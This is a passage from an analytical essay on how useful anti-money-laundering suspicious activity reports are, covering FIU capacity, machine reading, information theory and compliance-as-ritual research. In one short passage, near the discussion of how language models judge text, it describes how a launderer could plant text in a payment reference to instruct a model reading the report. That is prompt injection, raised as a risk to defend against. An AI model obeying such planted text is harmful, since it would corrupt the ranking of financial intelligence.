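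The Home Office thinks these figures are too low, for good reasons. SARs are confidential, so investigators often receive the intelligence with its source removed and don't know that it came from a SAR. Others forget by the time the case ends, or aren't sure how much a SAR must have helped before they should tick the box. But "assisted" could mean anything from revealing the whole scheme to confirming an address.

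The same difficulty exists in the United States, where officials at four agencies told GAO that they don't mention CTRs in warrants, court records or other evidence. Only 13% of agencies track their use of CTRs. Of the 23 that described how they do so, two measured results. Secrecy therefore makes useful reports look useless, though it also protects the people who file them. The UKFIU partly makes up for this by asking police forces twice a year for examples, which it publishes in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025). These examples show what a good report can achieve, but they don't measure how often that happens.

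Two estimates from 2017 are still widely cited. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of reports further. Its data end in 2014, before many FIUs had modern search tools, so the figure is out of date. Maxwell and Artingstall wrote for the British think tank RUSI that heads of FIUs thought 80% to 90% of reports had no operational value to active investigations. That estimate is an informed opinion rather than a count, and it leaves out the value reports might have to later investigations.

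### What the Cato critique gets right and wrong

Anthony uses FinCEN's figures to argue that Congress should abolish the reporting system. The article says that SARs initiated only 11.7% of IRS investigations and CTRs initiated 9.2%, but this misreads the figures. The 11.7% covers every kind of BSA filing, and the 9.2% is a share of that 11.7%.

| How the IRS-CI investigation began | Share of all investigations | Number, if there were 2,631 |
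| --- | --- | --- |
| A SAR (89.3% of 11.7%) | 10.4% | 275 |
| A CTR (9.2% of 11.7%) | 1.1% | 28 |
| Another BSA filing | 0.2% | 5 |
| Any BSA filing | 11.7% | 308 |

Anthony estimated the 2,631 by averaging earlier years because the IRS hadn't yet published its total for 2025. On that basis, the headline's 275 investigations are only the ones that began with a SAR. The article says its figure covers all BSA reports, but the figure for those should be about 308.

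These corrections don't help FinCEN much, since they make CTRs look even less productive than Anthony thought. The comparison with 28.7 million reports is a bigger problem, because those reports went to 464 agencies with access to FinCEN's search tool, and the 308 investigations belong to one of them. Anthony reasonably criticises FinCEN for not saying how many investigations at the FBI, Homeland Security or state police forces began with a report, but the missing figure shouldn't be treated as zero.

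The article also divides the FBI's 5,957 arrests by the 28.7 million reports to get a "success rate" of 0.02%. Three-quarters of those reports are CTRs, which institutions file without suspecting anyone, so nobody would expect most of them to lead to an arrest. One arrest may also draw on hundreds of reports, as in the award cases.

Anthony's criticism of FinCEN's user survey is stronger. About 1,400 people completed the survey in fiscal 2025, and around 90% gave favourable answers to nearly every question. For example, 91% of those who query the data considered it valuable against crime, and 90% said it helped them identify new leads. FinCEN admits in a footnote that response rates were below 80% and that it hasn't analysed whether non-respondents differ from respondents. People who find the database useless have less reason to respond. GAO had already judged these surveys unreliable.

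The 11.7% is compatible with the survey, in which 86% said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination, though Anthony also sees a contradiction between them. Suppose ten agents each open ten cases a year, and each starts one of them from a SAR. All ten would say they had used SARs to open a case, although only 10% of cases would have begun that way. CTRs show the same pattern. In GAO's survey, an estimated 67% of agencies at least occasionally used CTRs to identify the need for new investigations, but CTRs led to only about 35 cases a year at IRS-CI.

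We can therefore infer little about the share of reports that are useful from the share of users who are satisfied, because an agency can depend on the database every day and never open 95% of the reports in it.

### How many readers it would take

None of these figures shows how often somebody *checks* a report. Some DAML investigations must involve checking, and so must any case that reaches a court. But there doesn't seem to be a published count for any country, so the best substitute is to estimate how much checking the authorities have the capacity to do.

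If reading a SAR takes ten minutes, reading the 4.8 million SARs filed in the United States in fiscal 2025 would take 800,000 hours, or a year's work for 500 full-time employees at 1,600 hours each. If checking one takes four hours, checking them all would take 19.2 million hours, or a year's work for 12,000 employees.

| | SARs a year | Staff needed to read them all | Staff needed to check them all |
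| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4.8 million | 500 | 12,000 |
| United Kingdom | 866,616 | 90 | 2,200 |
| Jersey | 2,160 | less than 1 | 5 |

Both times are guesses. Ten minutes is probably more than enough for the many narratives that fill half a page or less. Four hours may be too short, because the checker would have to request the bank's documents, wait for them, and look for whatever the bank's analyst missed.

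Reading every SAR is more feasible than people often assume. About 100 people could have read every British SAR, and the UKFIU had over 150 staff in 2022 and was aiming for 201. FinCEN would need more than its current staff of about 300. But if each reader cost $150,000 a year, 500 of them would cost $75 million, a quarter of the roughly $300 million that Anthony gives as FinCEN's budget. That is also a tiny fraction of the $59 billion a year that financial institutions spend on compliance, according to an industry estimate Anthony cites.

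The readers also don't have to be FinCEN staff. FinCEN trained 15,300 users of BSA data in fiscal 2025. If they divided the year's SARs among themselves, each would read one or two per working day. In practice, they look up people they are already interested in, so several may read the same report while nobody reads most of the others.

Checking every SAR would take 12,000 people and cost about $1.8 billion a year, six times FinCEN's budget. If AI drafting doubled the number of SARs, it would take 24,000 people. Governments are unlikely to pay for that, and probably shouldn't.

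Reading every report might still be a poor use of 500 people. If only one report in ten has any operational value, a reader who spends ten minutes on each needs 100 minutes on average to find one, which seems worthwhile. Reading them all looks much less worthwhile if the aim is to start new tax investigations. IRS-CI opened roughly one investigation from a SAR for every 17,500 SARs filed, and reading that many takes one person almost two years. The true figure lies somewhere between 100 minutes and two years, since other agencies open cases too. But an investigator who reads only the reports that match a suspect's name will usually find more useful information in ten minutes than someone who reads the reports in order.

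### Whether an unread report still has value

The main defence of a system in which most reports go unread is that SARs form a searchable record, like a telephone directory, which is useful even though most of its entries go unused. On this view, a SAR is valuable because somebody may need it, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will be needed.

Investigators use BSA reports this way. GAO found that 47% of agencies search CTRs as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution. About 75% considered it very important that CTRs give them account information they can't find elsewhere. An agent who finds no reports on the furniture shop also learns something, if banks report consistently. The National Crime Agency says that SARs, taken together, can reveal patterns across a sector or region, or suspicious activity before and after a terrorist attack, that no single report would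 show.

Searching a large archive can still produce few leads. The UKFIU also matches its whole SAR database against travellers' declarations of cash carried across the border, and in 2023–24 this led to six referrals for further work.

Anthony objects that if reports are mostly useful once the police already have a suspect, the police could get the same information from the bank with a warrant. The article recounts a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN. He was delighted to hear that the FBI used FinCEN's data, and when he asked what for, he was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

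To get a warrant for bank records, an agent has to know which bank to ask, and a suspicious activity report or currency transaction report (CTR) may be the only sign that an account exists. FinCEN can also look for accounts through a programme called 314(a), which lets it ask nearly 14,000 institutions whether they hold accounts for people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025, it sent out 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people or organisations and received 64,259 positive responses. GAO asked agencies whether they could have used this programme if they hadn't had CTRs. About 66% said yes, but only 25% thought it would have been similarly efficient.

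A replacement exists, but it is slower and covers fewer crimes. Counting searches can't settle whether the extra speed justifies keeping files on millions of people who are never charged with anything, because that is a question about privacy.

The directory argument is also much stronger for the report than for the narrative. Agencies find CTRs useful even though they contain no explanation. The narrative starts to matter when an agent opens the matching report and wants to know what the bank thought was wrong. If that happens to one SAR in twenty, the other nineteen narratives go unread, but the bank can't know in advance which one to write with care.

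Access figures can't easily show whether longer narratives make the archive better. GAO found that agencies accessed CTRs naming many people more often than others, but warned that this may only be because those reports contain more names that can match a search. An AI system that mentions every counterparty in its narrative would probably make a SAR turn up in more searches too. The SAR would look more heavily used, but agents would spend more time opening reports unrelated to their cases.

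Reports also stay in the archive longer than banks have to keep the supporting evidence, which is only five years. GAO's data suggest that agencies open some CTRs for the first time after more than five years, and they may well do the same with SARs. An agent who finds the report on the furniture shop in its seventh year can still read that the wires had no evident connection with the business, but the bank may have already destroyed the loan file containing the import contract.

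## What changes when software reads the reports

Reading one year of American SARs would take about 500 people, so FIUs have long used software to choose what people read. In 2015, FinCEN's director told Congress that automated rules screened new filings every day and flagged those analysts should review. Since then, FIUs have redesigned their forms so that software can use more of each report. It's less clear whether the software uses the narrative or, when it does, how it processes the bank's argument.

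### What FIUs do by machine

Britain publishes the most detail about its methods. In 2023–24 the UK Financial Intelligence Unit replaced its old online form with the SAR Portal, which added over 180 structured fields, each for one specific item such as a passport number, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*. Firms that report in bulk now send reports through a direct connection between computer systems instead of emailing encrypted data files. The new routes carried 31% of SARs in 2023–24 and about 98% the next year, according to the agency.

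A lot now depends on firms filling in the boxes correctly. The National Crime Agency's *UKFIU SARs Best Practice Guidance* (2025) warns that searches may miss details that appear only in the free text. The UKFIU's systems use the main subject's postcode to decide which police force or other agency gets the report. Glossary codes, tags for particular threats, help staff find urgent reports quickly. The narrative can't exceed 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, and firms can't attach documents.

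Suppose the furniture-repair shop were in Leeds and its bank put the trading company's account number in the narrative but not in the matching field. A police officer who searched for that number might never find the report. The date-of-birth field accepts only a full date, so a firm that knows just the month and year has to put them in the narrative. Software that could read prose reliably would help in both cases.

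The narrative also carries tags. In May 2026, the National Crime Agency's *SARs in Action* (2026) asked firms reporting certain transfers between Britain and the Western Balkans to type "XXJMLXX" in the narrative and a second code in a separate field. A search for the tag will find the report whatever else the narrative contains. The guidance also tells firms to explain in the narrative why they chose a glossary code, which is meant to prevent careless tagging, but a drafting tool can write a plausible explanation for almost any code.

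Police are moving to a new search system, the SARs Digital Service. Over 1,600 officials were using it by May 2026, and the National Crime Agency had opened it to every organisation with permission to use SARs. The older systems are still running because the new one can't yet do everything they can. Users praise its layout, but it's too early to tell whether it finds better leads. The government is also paying for more people. A regional team that looks for leads in SARs has contributed to almost 150 arrests since 2020, and the Home Office and the Treasury have agreed to increase its funding.

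AUSTRAC uses AI-based analytics to detect signs of financial crime. It is also testing generative AI, including in a pilot to help write intelligence products. As of May 2026, it had not deployed AI that makes decisions without human intervention. However, Australia's rules exempt the agency's intelligence work from disclosures about AI use, so its public statement may leave out the uses most relevant here. It is hard to tell from outside whether any FIU routinely uses language models to summarise narratives.

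The European Union plans to automate more of how reports pass from firms to FIUs. In July 2026 its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA, published a draft common format for reporting suspicions. Firms would choose the relevant items from a shared set of data points, and AMLA (2026) expects FIUs to process the reports faster. The templates would bind every FIU in the EU and every firm that automates its reporting instead of using an FIU's own platform, according to AMLA's *Consultation on the draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026). The European Union (2024) had given AMLA until 10 July 2026 to submit the draft for adoption, but the timetable has slipped, and comments are open until 20 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026).

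AMLA also proposed rules for passing reports between EU countries. FIUs' shared network could apply their criteria automatically, and AMLA (2026) sees an advantage in an approach that "relies less on case-by-case judgement". Under AMLA's *Final Report ITS under Article 81(1) AMLR* (2026), the European Public Prosecutor's Office is due to receive FIUs' reports from July 2028 in a format its case-management system can import automatically.

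If the furniture shop were in the EU, software might send the report abroad based only on the country of the receiving account, before anyone had read why the bank found the wires odd. That is a reasonable way to route a report, since the right destination doesn't depend on the bank's argument. But the false sentence about the wires could then reach a second country's database without anyone in the first country having read it.

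### From data to prose and back

The bank starts with an eleven-row table listing the date, branch and amount of each of the shop owner's deposits. Its drafting tool turns the table into a sentence: the customer made eleven cash deposits of between $8,900 and $9,700, totaling $102,300. Software at the FIU can extract those figures into a new table, but it can't recover the eleven rows, because the sentence included only the count, the range and the total. If a language model then summarises the result for a police officer, it turns the data into prose a second time.

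The original table doesn't explain why the transactions are suspicious, so somebody has to write an argument connecting the deposits, the expected $6,000 a month and the wires. The British form therefore asks for suspicious transactions in fields and the reasoning in prose, and an American bank can attach a spreadsheet. Putting the data into prose does the most harm when software then has to extract facts that the bank already had in exact form.

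Judgements can circulate in the same way. The draft EU format has fields for the firm's internal risk rating, negative news and other free text, according to HRIF.EU (2026), a group that campaigns for human rights in finance. Suppose the bank's model rates the shop owner as high-risk because of the deposits, and the FIU's model then treats that rating as a further reason for concern. The same deposits would count twice, and two systems would seem to have flagged the owner independently. HRIF.EU objects that a risk score is an institution's opinion, not evidence of crime.

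### What software can't recover from the text

Information theory sets a limit on what any reader can get from a narrative. Let *X* be the bank's case data, *Y* the narrative that a program writes from *X*, and *Z* whatever the FIU's software extracts from *Y* alone. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) measures how much *Y* reduces our uncertainty about *X*. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The *data-processing inequality* states that

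I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

So the extracted data can't hold more information about the case data than the narrative did, however good the software is.

The proof is short. We can split the information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X* in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Because *Z* comes from *Y* alone, it adds no information about *X* once *Y* is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Y) is at least as large as I(X;Z).

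Suppose a deposit is equally likely to be any of eight amounts, from $8,900 to $9,600 in steps of $100, and the money goes to one of four equally likely accounts abroad. It takes three yes-or-no questions to identify the amount and two to identify the account, or five bits in total. The draft rounds the amount to the nearest $500 and mentions only "an account abroad". Four of the amounts round to $9,000 and four to $9,500, so the draft keeps one of the five bits.

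| | Amount | Account | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case data | 3 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Narrative | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Extracted data, if the software makes no mistakes | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Extracted data, if it confuses $9,000 with $9,500 one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The software could still fill in an exact amount and an account number, but each would be a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right. An officer who saw only the finished table might not know they were guesses.

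The inequality concerns the quantity of information, not its usefulness, and one well-chosen sentence can help an investigator more than a thousand rows of payments. It also applies only to software that works from *Y* alone. Software that also has another bank's SAR on the trading company might find the account number there. Machine reading has an advantage here because the UKFIU's database holds over 4.7 million reports, and no analyst could compare a new one with all of them.

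A human writer can add information too. Let *T* be the truth about the shop owner. If the narrative *Y* depends only on the case data *X*, the same inequality gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;X), so the narrative can't contain more information about the owner than the data does. A writer who knows something that isn't in the data, such as a branch employee who saw a stranger hand the owner the cash, can exceed that limit.

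In a British case from *SARs in Action*, a monitoring system flagged a customer's payments, and the bank came to suspect that the customer was working illegally. It asked for proof of the right to work and received a passport showing that the customer's permission to stay had expired, a fact that wasn't in the payment data. The law enforcement agency that received the bank's report hadn't known about the customer, and its investigation ended in the forfeiture of over £20,000.

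An AI agent that searches the news or opens the loan file also adds information. A language model's general knowledge of furniture imports could help it interpret the wires, but that knowledge includes nothing about this owner. The loss is therefore greatest when a drafting tool works from a fixed set of data and the analyst who approves the text adds nothing.

HRIF.EU argues against sending the FIU every piece of case data at the outset. EU law already separates what firms must report on their own initiative from what FIUs can request afterwards, and the group wants the first report to explain the suspicion and leave the wider account history for a targeted request. This is compatible with the inequality because the bank still has *X*, so the FIU can ask for any missing detail as long as the bank has kept the file. The drawback is that an FIU can't search for patterns in data it never received.

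### How language models judge what they read

The wording of reports may also influence how software ranks them by importance. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between items described by a person and items described by a language model. When the items were consumer products, GPT-4 chose the ones with GPT-4's descriptions about nine times in ten. People did so just over a third of the time, so the model's preference probably wasn't just because its descriptions were better. With scientific papers, the gap was much smaller and people also tended to prefer the AI's version.

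If an FIU's software had the same preference, it would rank a bank's AI-written report above one an estate agent typed by hand, even if the facts were equally serious. The estate agent's report might well be more valuable, since small firms often know their customers personally.

Length can also mislead a model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Better models therefore seem largely able to overcome this problem.

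Errors are harder for software to catch. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged 2,400 answers, for instance by inserting factual mistakes, and asked five language models to grade them. On average, the models missed the drop in quality more than half the time. The best AI reviewer in Litvak's more recent test caught most of the planted errors, but omissions remained a weak point.

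None of these experiments used SARs or other financial reports, and the first three tested models that are now several generations old. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a system built by an FIU today might perform, but the experiments do show which weaknesses the FIU should test for. The evaluation of Co-Investigator AI used a language model to compare SAR narratives, but it tested the drafts, not the model's judgement.

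An FIU would also have to allow for suspects writing some of a report's text. Customers choose the reference on a payment, and a drafting tool may copy it into the narrative. A launderer could use the reference to make a payment sound harmless or to instruct the language model that reads the report.

### Whether machine reading solves the capacity problem

The case for machine reading is its low cost. If a language model can read a SAR for one cent, reading the 4.8 million filed in the United States in fiscal 2025 would cost $48,000, compared with $75 million for human readers. Software can't replace the people who check reports against evidence, but it could pick out reports for them to check.

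Suppose 1% of those SARs deserve an investigation. The software flags 90% of that 1% and mistakenly flags some of the others. Checking a report takes four hours, as in the earlier estimate.

| Reports that staff check | Number | Share that deserve an investigation | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 4,800,000 | 1% | 12,000 |
| Flagged reports, if the software wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 280,800 | 15% | 700 |
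| Flagged reports, if it wrongly flags 10% of the rest | 518,400 | 8% | 1,300 |

These accuracy figures are invented, but the reduction is so large that the software could be much less accurate and still be worth using. The last row shows the effect of bias if fluent drafts make weak cases look strong and the rate of false flags doubles. The authorities then need almost twice as many people. In either case, the software also misses 4,800 reports that deserved an investigation.

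Critics of automation can reply that nobody is responsible for understanding the reports. An analyst at the bank approves the draft on the shop owner in forty seconds, and the FIU's software ranks it high. If an agent then relies on it, nobody will have examined the sentence about the wires, but the bank can truthfully say that it only reported a suspicion, the FIU that it only sorted the reports, and the agent that both had found the case serious.

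This objection is serious if agencies act on flagged reports without checking them. If someone first asks for the bank's documents, it matters much less that two programs handled the text, because that person is an accountable reader and may find the import contract.

Reports that the software ranks low may never be read by a person. AUSTRAC's assurance about human intervention applies to decisions and administrative action. Leaving a report at the bottom of a list is in practice also a decision, but it's unclear whether the assurance covers it.

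Software can probably solve most of the problem of retrieving and reading reports. It makes checking more manageable, if agencies use the time they save to check.

### Evidence that would decide between the two positions

An FIU could answer much of this by having someone read a random sample of the reports that its software did not flag. In the example above, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 reports that deserve an investigation. If the reader found 100, the software would be doing no better than chance. At ten minutes per report, reading the sample would take one person about a year.

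To test whether writing style biases the software's ranking, the FIU could take closed cases with known outcomes, write a plain and a polished narrative for each from the same facts, and compare the rankings. It could also run the software on the structured fields alone. If the same reports still ranked highest, the narrative made no difference to the software and could be useful only to human readers.

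HRIF.EU wants AMLA to monitor false positives, inaccurate data and indirect discrimination once the EU's format is in use. Those figures would show how often the system harms people such as the shop owner. For the dispute over accountability, the most informative figure would be the share of flagged reports for which a named official obtained the bank's evidence before anyone acted. A high share would mean that machine reading had made room for human judgement, while a share close to zero would mean the critics were right. No FIU seems to have published this figure.

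## What research on compliance says about documents that become rituals

Many institutions have no measure of whether their work succeeds. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. Their explanation, which has shaped most later research on symbolic compliance, is that many organisations survive by looking properly run, and a test of their results could spoil that impression.

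### Procedures that nobody tests

Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a scale. At one end are firms whose customers can judge the product, so their survival often depends on efficiency. At the other end are organisations such as schools and government agencies, whose output is hard to judge. Outsiders instead judge them by whether they have the departments, policies and professionals expected of them. Adopting these brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work.

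The adopted rules often fit the daily work badly. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit a school's students. The school can keep the curriculum on paper and let teachers do what works. Meyer and Rowan call this gap between an organisation's formal documents and what it does *decoupling*. Inspection would reveal the gap, so managers keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate, often by accepting formal categories at face value.

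The work of a bank's compliance department is relatively hard to judge, because nobody can easily tell how much money laundering it has prevented. It is much easier to count the alerts it reviewed and the reports it filed on time. On this theory, those counts will gradually replace the goal, even if everyone involved is sincere. Meyer and Rowan write that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether such organisations serve society worse overall.

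Meyer and Rowan's article illustrates its propositions but doesn't test them. Its theory is also a little too easy to fit to the facts. FinCEN gives banks little feedback, which looks like the avoidance of evaluation that the theory predicts, but secrecy is an ordinary reason for that. FinCEN also gives annual awards and publishes very favorable user surveys, which look like the predicted "displays of confidence", but the award-winning prosecutions were real. A better test would be whether an agency declines to measure its results even when measuring them would take little effort. A financial intelligence unit that let software rank its reports but wouldn't assign one person to read a sample of the low-ranked ones would be good evidence for the theory.

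### Checking that there is a check

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Power describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and environmental performance. An auditor can't watch every operation or lesson, and may not be able to judge the ones they see. So the auditor checks whether the hospital has a system for checking itself, and the hospital responds by producing evidence of one.

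American bank examiners mainly judge a bank's process for deciding whether to file a report. An AI system that logs every step is convenient for this kind of audit because it produces evidence of a process with very little effort. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) uses a model built around the audit trail to explain why auditing keeps growing despite decades of criticism. In the model, auditing helps create the conditions for its own expansion. For instance, a bank that logs its drafting agent's work may soon need a policy on the logs, and then someone to review compliance with the policy. Power adds that auditing doesn't necessarily undermine the work it examines and may improve it.

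Supervisors do sometimes look beyond the compliance system to individual cases. Canada's FIU, FINTRAC, fined First Nations Bank of Canada $601,139.80 after finding that it had failed to report suspicious transactions in 31% of the case files reviewed, according to AMLP Forum's *FINTRAC imposes a $601,139.80 penalty on First Nations Bank of Canada*. Somebody must have read those files and disagreed with the bank about the facts. According to the same notice, FINTRAC also faulted the bank for not keeping its written policies up to date and approved by a senior officer, which is closer to what Power describes. The problem found in the case files was missing reports, which isn't evidence of whether examiners catch a wrong reason in a report that the bank did file.

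### When courts accept the paperwork

Research on American employment law suggests that outsiders may mistake decoupled procedures for real compliance, which makes decoupling more of a problem. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes *legal endogeneity*, a process in which the organisations that a law regulates shape what courts think compliance means. Discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, and employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Organisations came to treat these as signs of compliance, and judges later did too.

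Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the mere presence of compliance structures, such as grievance procedures, as evidence about whether discrimination had occurred. Part of this correlation may run the other way. A judge who has already decided for the employer can mention the grievance procedure to make the opinion look stronger. In that case, the opinion gives a reason that did not lead to the decision, and the procedure mattered less than the correlation suggests.

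Legal scholar Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) cites cases in which courts deferred heavily to employers' compliance measures. In one, an employer won because it had a policy against sexual harassment, a complaint procedure that the employee hadn't used, and a two-hour training session. In another, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court held that the company didn't know about the harassment, because its policy named different channels for complaints. The Supreme Court had never declared that a policy alone was enough.

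Something similar happened in anti-money-laundering supervision in Denmark, Estonia and Sweden. While money laundering was a peripheral concern for supervisors, large banks strongly influenced what compliance meant. Deference to the banks can be reversed, but here it took scandals over money flowing through the Baltic states to raise the stakes and make supervision more active.

For SAR narratives, an examiner is usually in the judge's position. If most banks buy similar drafting tools, examiners may come to expect a good narrative to have the tools' headings and lists of red flags. An analyst who typed four plain sentences about the furniture-repair shop might then seem careless. This is a prediction from the theory, and there seems to be no evidence on it yet.

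### Why imitation gets easier

Many American laws reduce a company's liability for its employees' misconduct if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec argues that courts and regulators can see the programme but cannot easily tell whether it works, and that its outward signs are "easily mimicked". A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy a programme as a kind of insurance. Honest companies have to buy the same programme, because an employee will break the law sooner or later and companies without a programme are treated harshly.

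Krawiec's review found little evidence at the time that compliance programmes change behaviour. Over 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code, but many studies found no significant link between codes and conduct. In one of the more careful studies, a researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. They couldn't give specific instances in which the code had changed what they did, and some had never looked at it. The studies on both sides rely heavily on self-reports, so they can't rule out that codes have some effect. Krawiec also thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations.

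A well-written SAR narrative used to be harder to mimic than an ethics code. Suppose a bank's analysts properly investigate 80% of cases, and that 90% of the narratives look thorough when they do and 30% when they don't. If a narrative looks thorough, an examiner can be 92% confident that the analysts properly investigated the case. If it looks poor, that falls to 36%, so the examiner can tell which cases to look into.

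Now suppose the bank buys a drafting tool that makes 99% of narratives look thorough, whether or not anyone investigated. After reading any narrative, the examiner is 80% confident that the case was investigated, the same as before reading it (these figures are invented). The bank investigates as many cases as before and its narratives have improved, but the examiner can no longer learn anything from them about the bank's diligence. This weakens supervision, though investigators may still find the improved text easier to use.

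### Following the rules without reaching the goal

So far, decoupling has meant a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue from a review of existing research that another kind, *means–ends decoupling*, has become more common and more important. In this kind, an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but does not achieve what the policy is for.

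Suppose the bank's policy says that an analyst must investigate every alert before approving a report. If the analyst approves the report on the shop owner in forty seconds, the bank's practice departs from its policy. Suppose instead that the analyst spends a whole day on the case, opens the loan file and writes an accurate narrative about the deposits. The bank has then followed its policy, but if no investigator ever needs the narrative, the work doesn't achieve the policy's purpose.

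AI drafting can widen either gap, because it makes it easier to approve a report without investigating and also lets conscientious banks produce more good reports than anyone can use. The two problems need different remedies. Closer inspection should help when analysts don't investigate, but it doesn't help with accurate reports that nobody needs, and it may make that problem worse if the bank responds by documenting even more.

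According to Bromley and Powell, organisations in this second situation become more complex, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals, because they keep monitoring activities whose effects they can't see. Financial crime reporting has some of these features, but they are weak evidence that it is in the same situation. Co-Investigator AI uses about a dozen components to write one narrative, some of them only to check the others, partly because simpler systems produced narratives with false transactions. The British, American and European authorities have all recently changed or proposed changing their forms or filing rules, but an FIU that redesigns a form so that police can search for an account number is pursuing its goal quite directly.

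Firms also decouple their practices from their stated policies for different reasons. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways. Some did so deliberately, which is easier when outsiders know less than the firm does. In others, the gap between policy and practice emerged unplanned as managers in different places responded to conflicting demands. A bank's reports could become a ritual in this unplanned way if its technology department buys a drafting tool to save time, its compliance department assumes analysts still investigate as before, and managers raise the analysts' targets.

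### What compliance staff say about their work

Researchers can learn whether analysts write for investigators, for examiners or to protect themselves only by asking them, but few have done so. *Reorienting the lens*, which proposes a research agenda on money-laundering prevention officers, describes the officers' insights and experiences as often overlooked.

For *Policing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, Iafolla (2012) interviewed 40 employees in randomly selected Toronto branches of a large Canadian bank: 19 tellers, 11 customer service managers and 10 people who did some of both jobs. Iafolla could not watch real transactions because of privacy and secrecy rules, so the interviews described invented ones, such as a large deposit or a wire transfer abroad, and asked employees what they would do. Their answers may reflect their training more than what they do when customers are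 waiting.

Tellers at this bank report unusual transactions to colleagues, and the bank combines these internal reports with other information before deciding whether to tell FINTRAC, the FIU. The forms can include what the customer wore, how they behaved, and even the smell and condition of the banknotes. These details aren't in the account data, and they could be exactly what an investigator needs. If a drafting tool receives only the transactions, its narrative will omit these observations, which are the least ritual part of the reporting process.

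For *Cops, Firefighters, and Scapegoats*, Eren (2021) interviewed 22 senior anti-money-laundering specialists at major US banks about what success means in a job that combines regulation, law enforcement and profit. The "scapegoats" of the title fit the idea of defensive filing, since people who expect to be blamed have a reason to write for whoever will assign the blame. Anti-money-laundering professionals have also built private standards more elaborate than the law requires, partly to win regulators' approval and partly to advance their careers.

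Habit seems to matter as well. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,497 experts and interviewed nine for *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*. They found that experts often rely heavily on their own organisation's established practice. This can be reasonable, because a bank that has seen thousands of cases may have learned from them. But a drafting tool that retrieves the bank's earlier narratives would strengthen the habit whether or not the practice is good.

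Staff know about these problems. *Financial Surveillance*, by Amicelle and Favarel-Garrigues, examines criticism of the rules by the people who apply them. Iafolla, who later studied Canadian institutions with Amicelle, says in the University of Waterloo's *Bank customers’ financial activities being heavily policed* that the system doesn't allow proper consideration of "people's real-life experiences and contexts". The shop owner's import contract is an example of such context.

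These studies make it plausible that analysts write many narratives with a regulator in mind, but they don't measure how many. Researchers don't seem to have watched analysts write SAR narratives and asked them whom each part was for. The question may need to be reworded for analysts who edit AI drafts, since they may have left a sentence in without having any reader in mind.

### The photocopier experiment

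Readers can also contribute to a ritual by responding to the presence of a reason and ignoring its content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the famous evidence for this. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

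| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a big one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script, roughly "favour plus reason means yes", until agreeing takes enough effort to make them pay attention.

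They also tested written documents, which are closer to our subject. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a sheet of paper containing only an instruction to return it to a room that didn't exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who received it as an unsigned request, like most of the collected memos, returned it. Of the 30 who received it in less familiar formats, 18 did.

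The difference between the formats depends on about three people, although the result resembles ritual documentation on a small scale. The secretaries may also have been thinking sensibly, since returning a sheet of paper takes a few seconds and ignoring an instruction from an unknown superior might cause trouble. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects may have been thinking about something other than what the researchers considered relevant.

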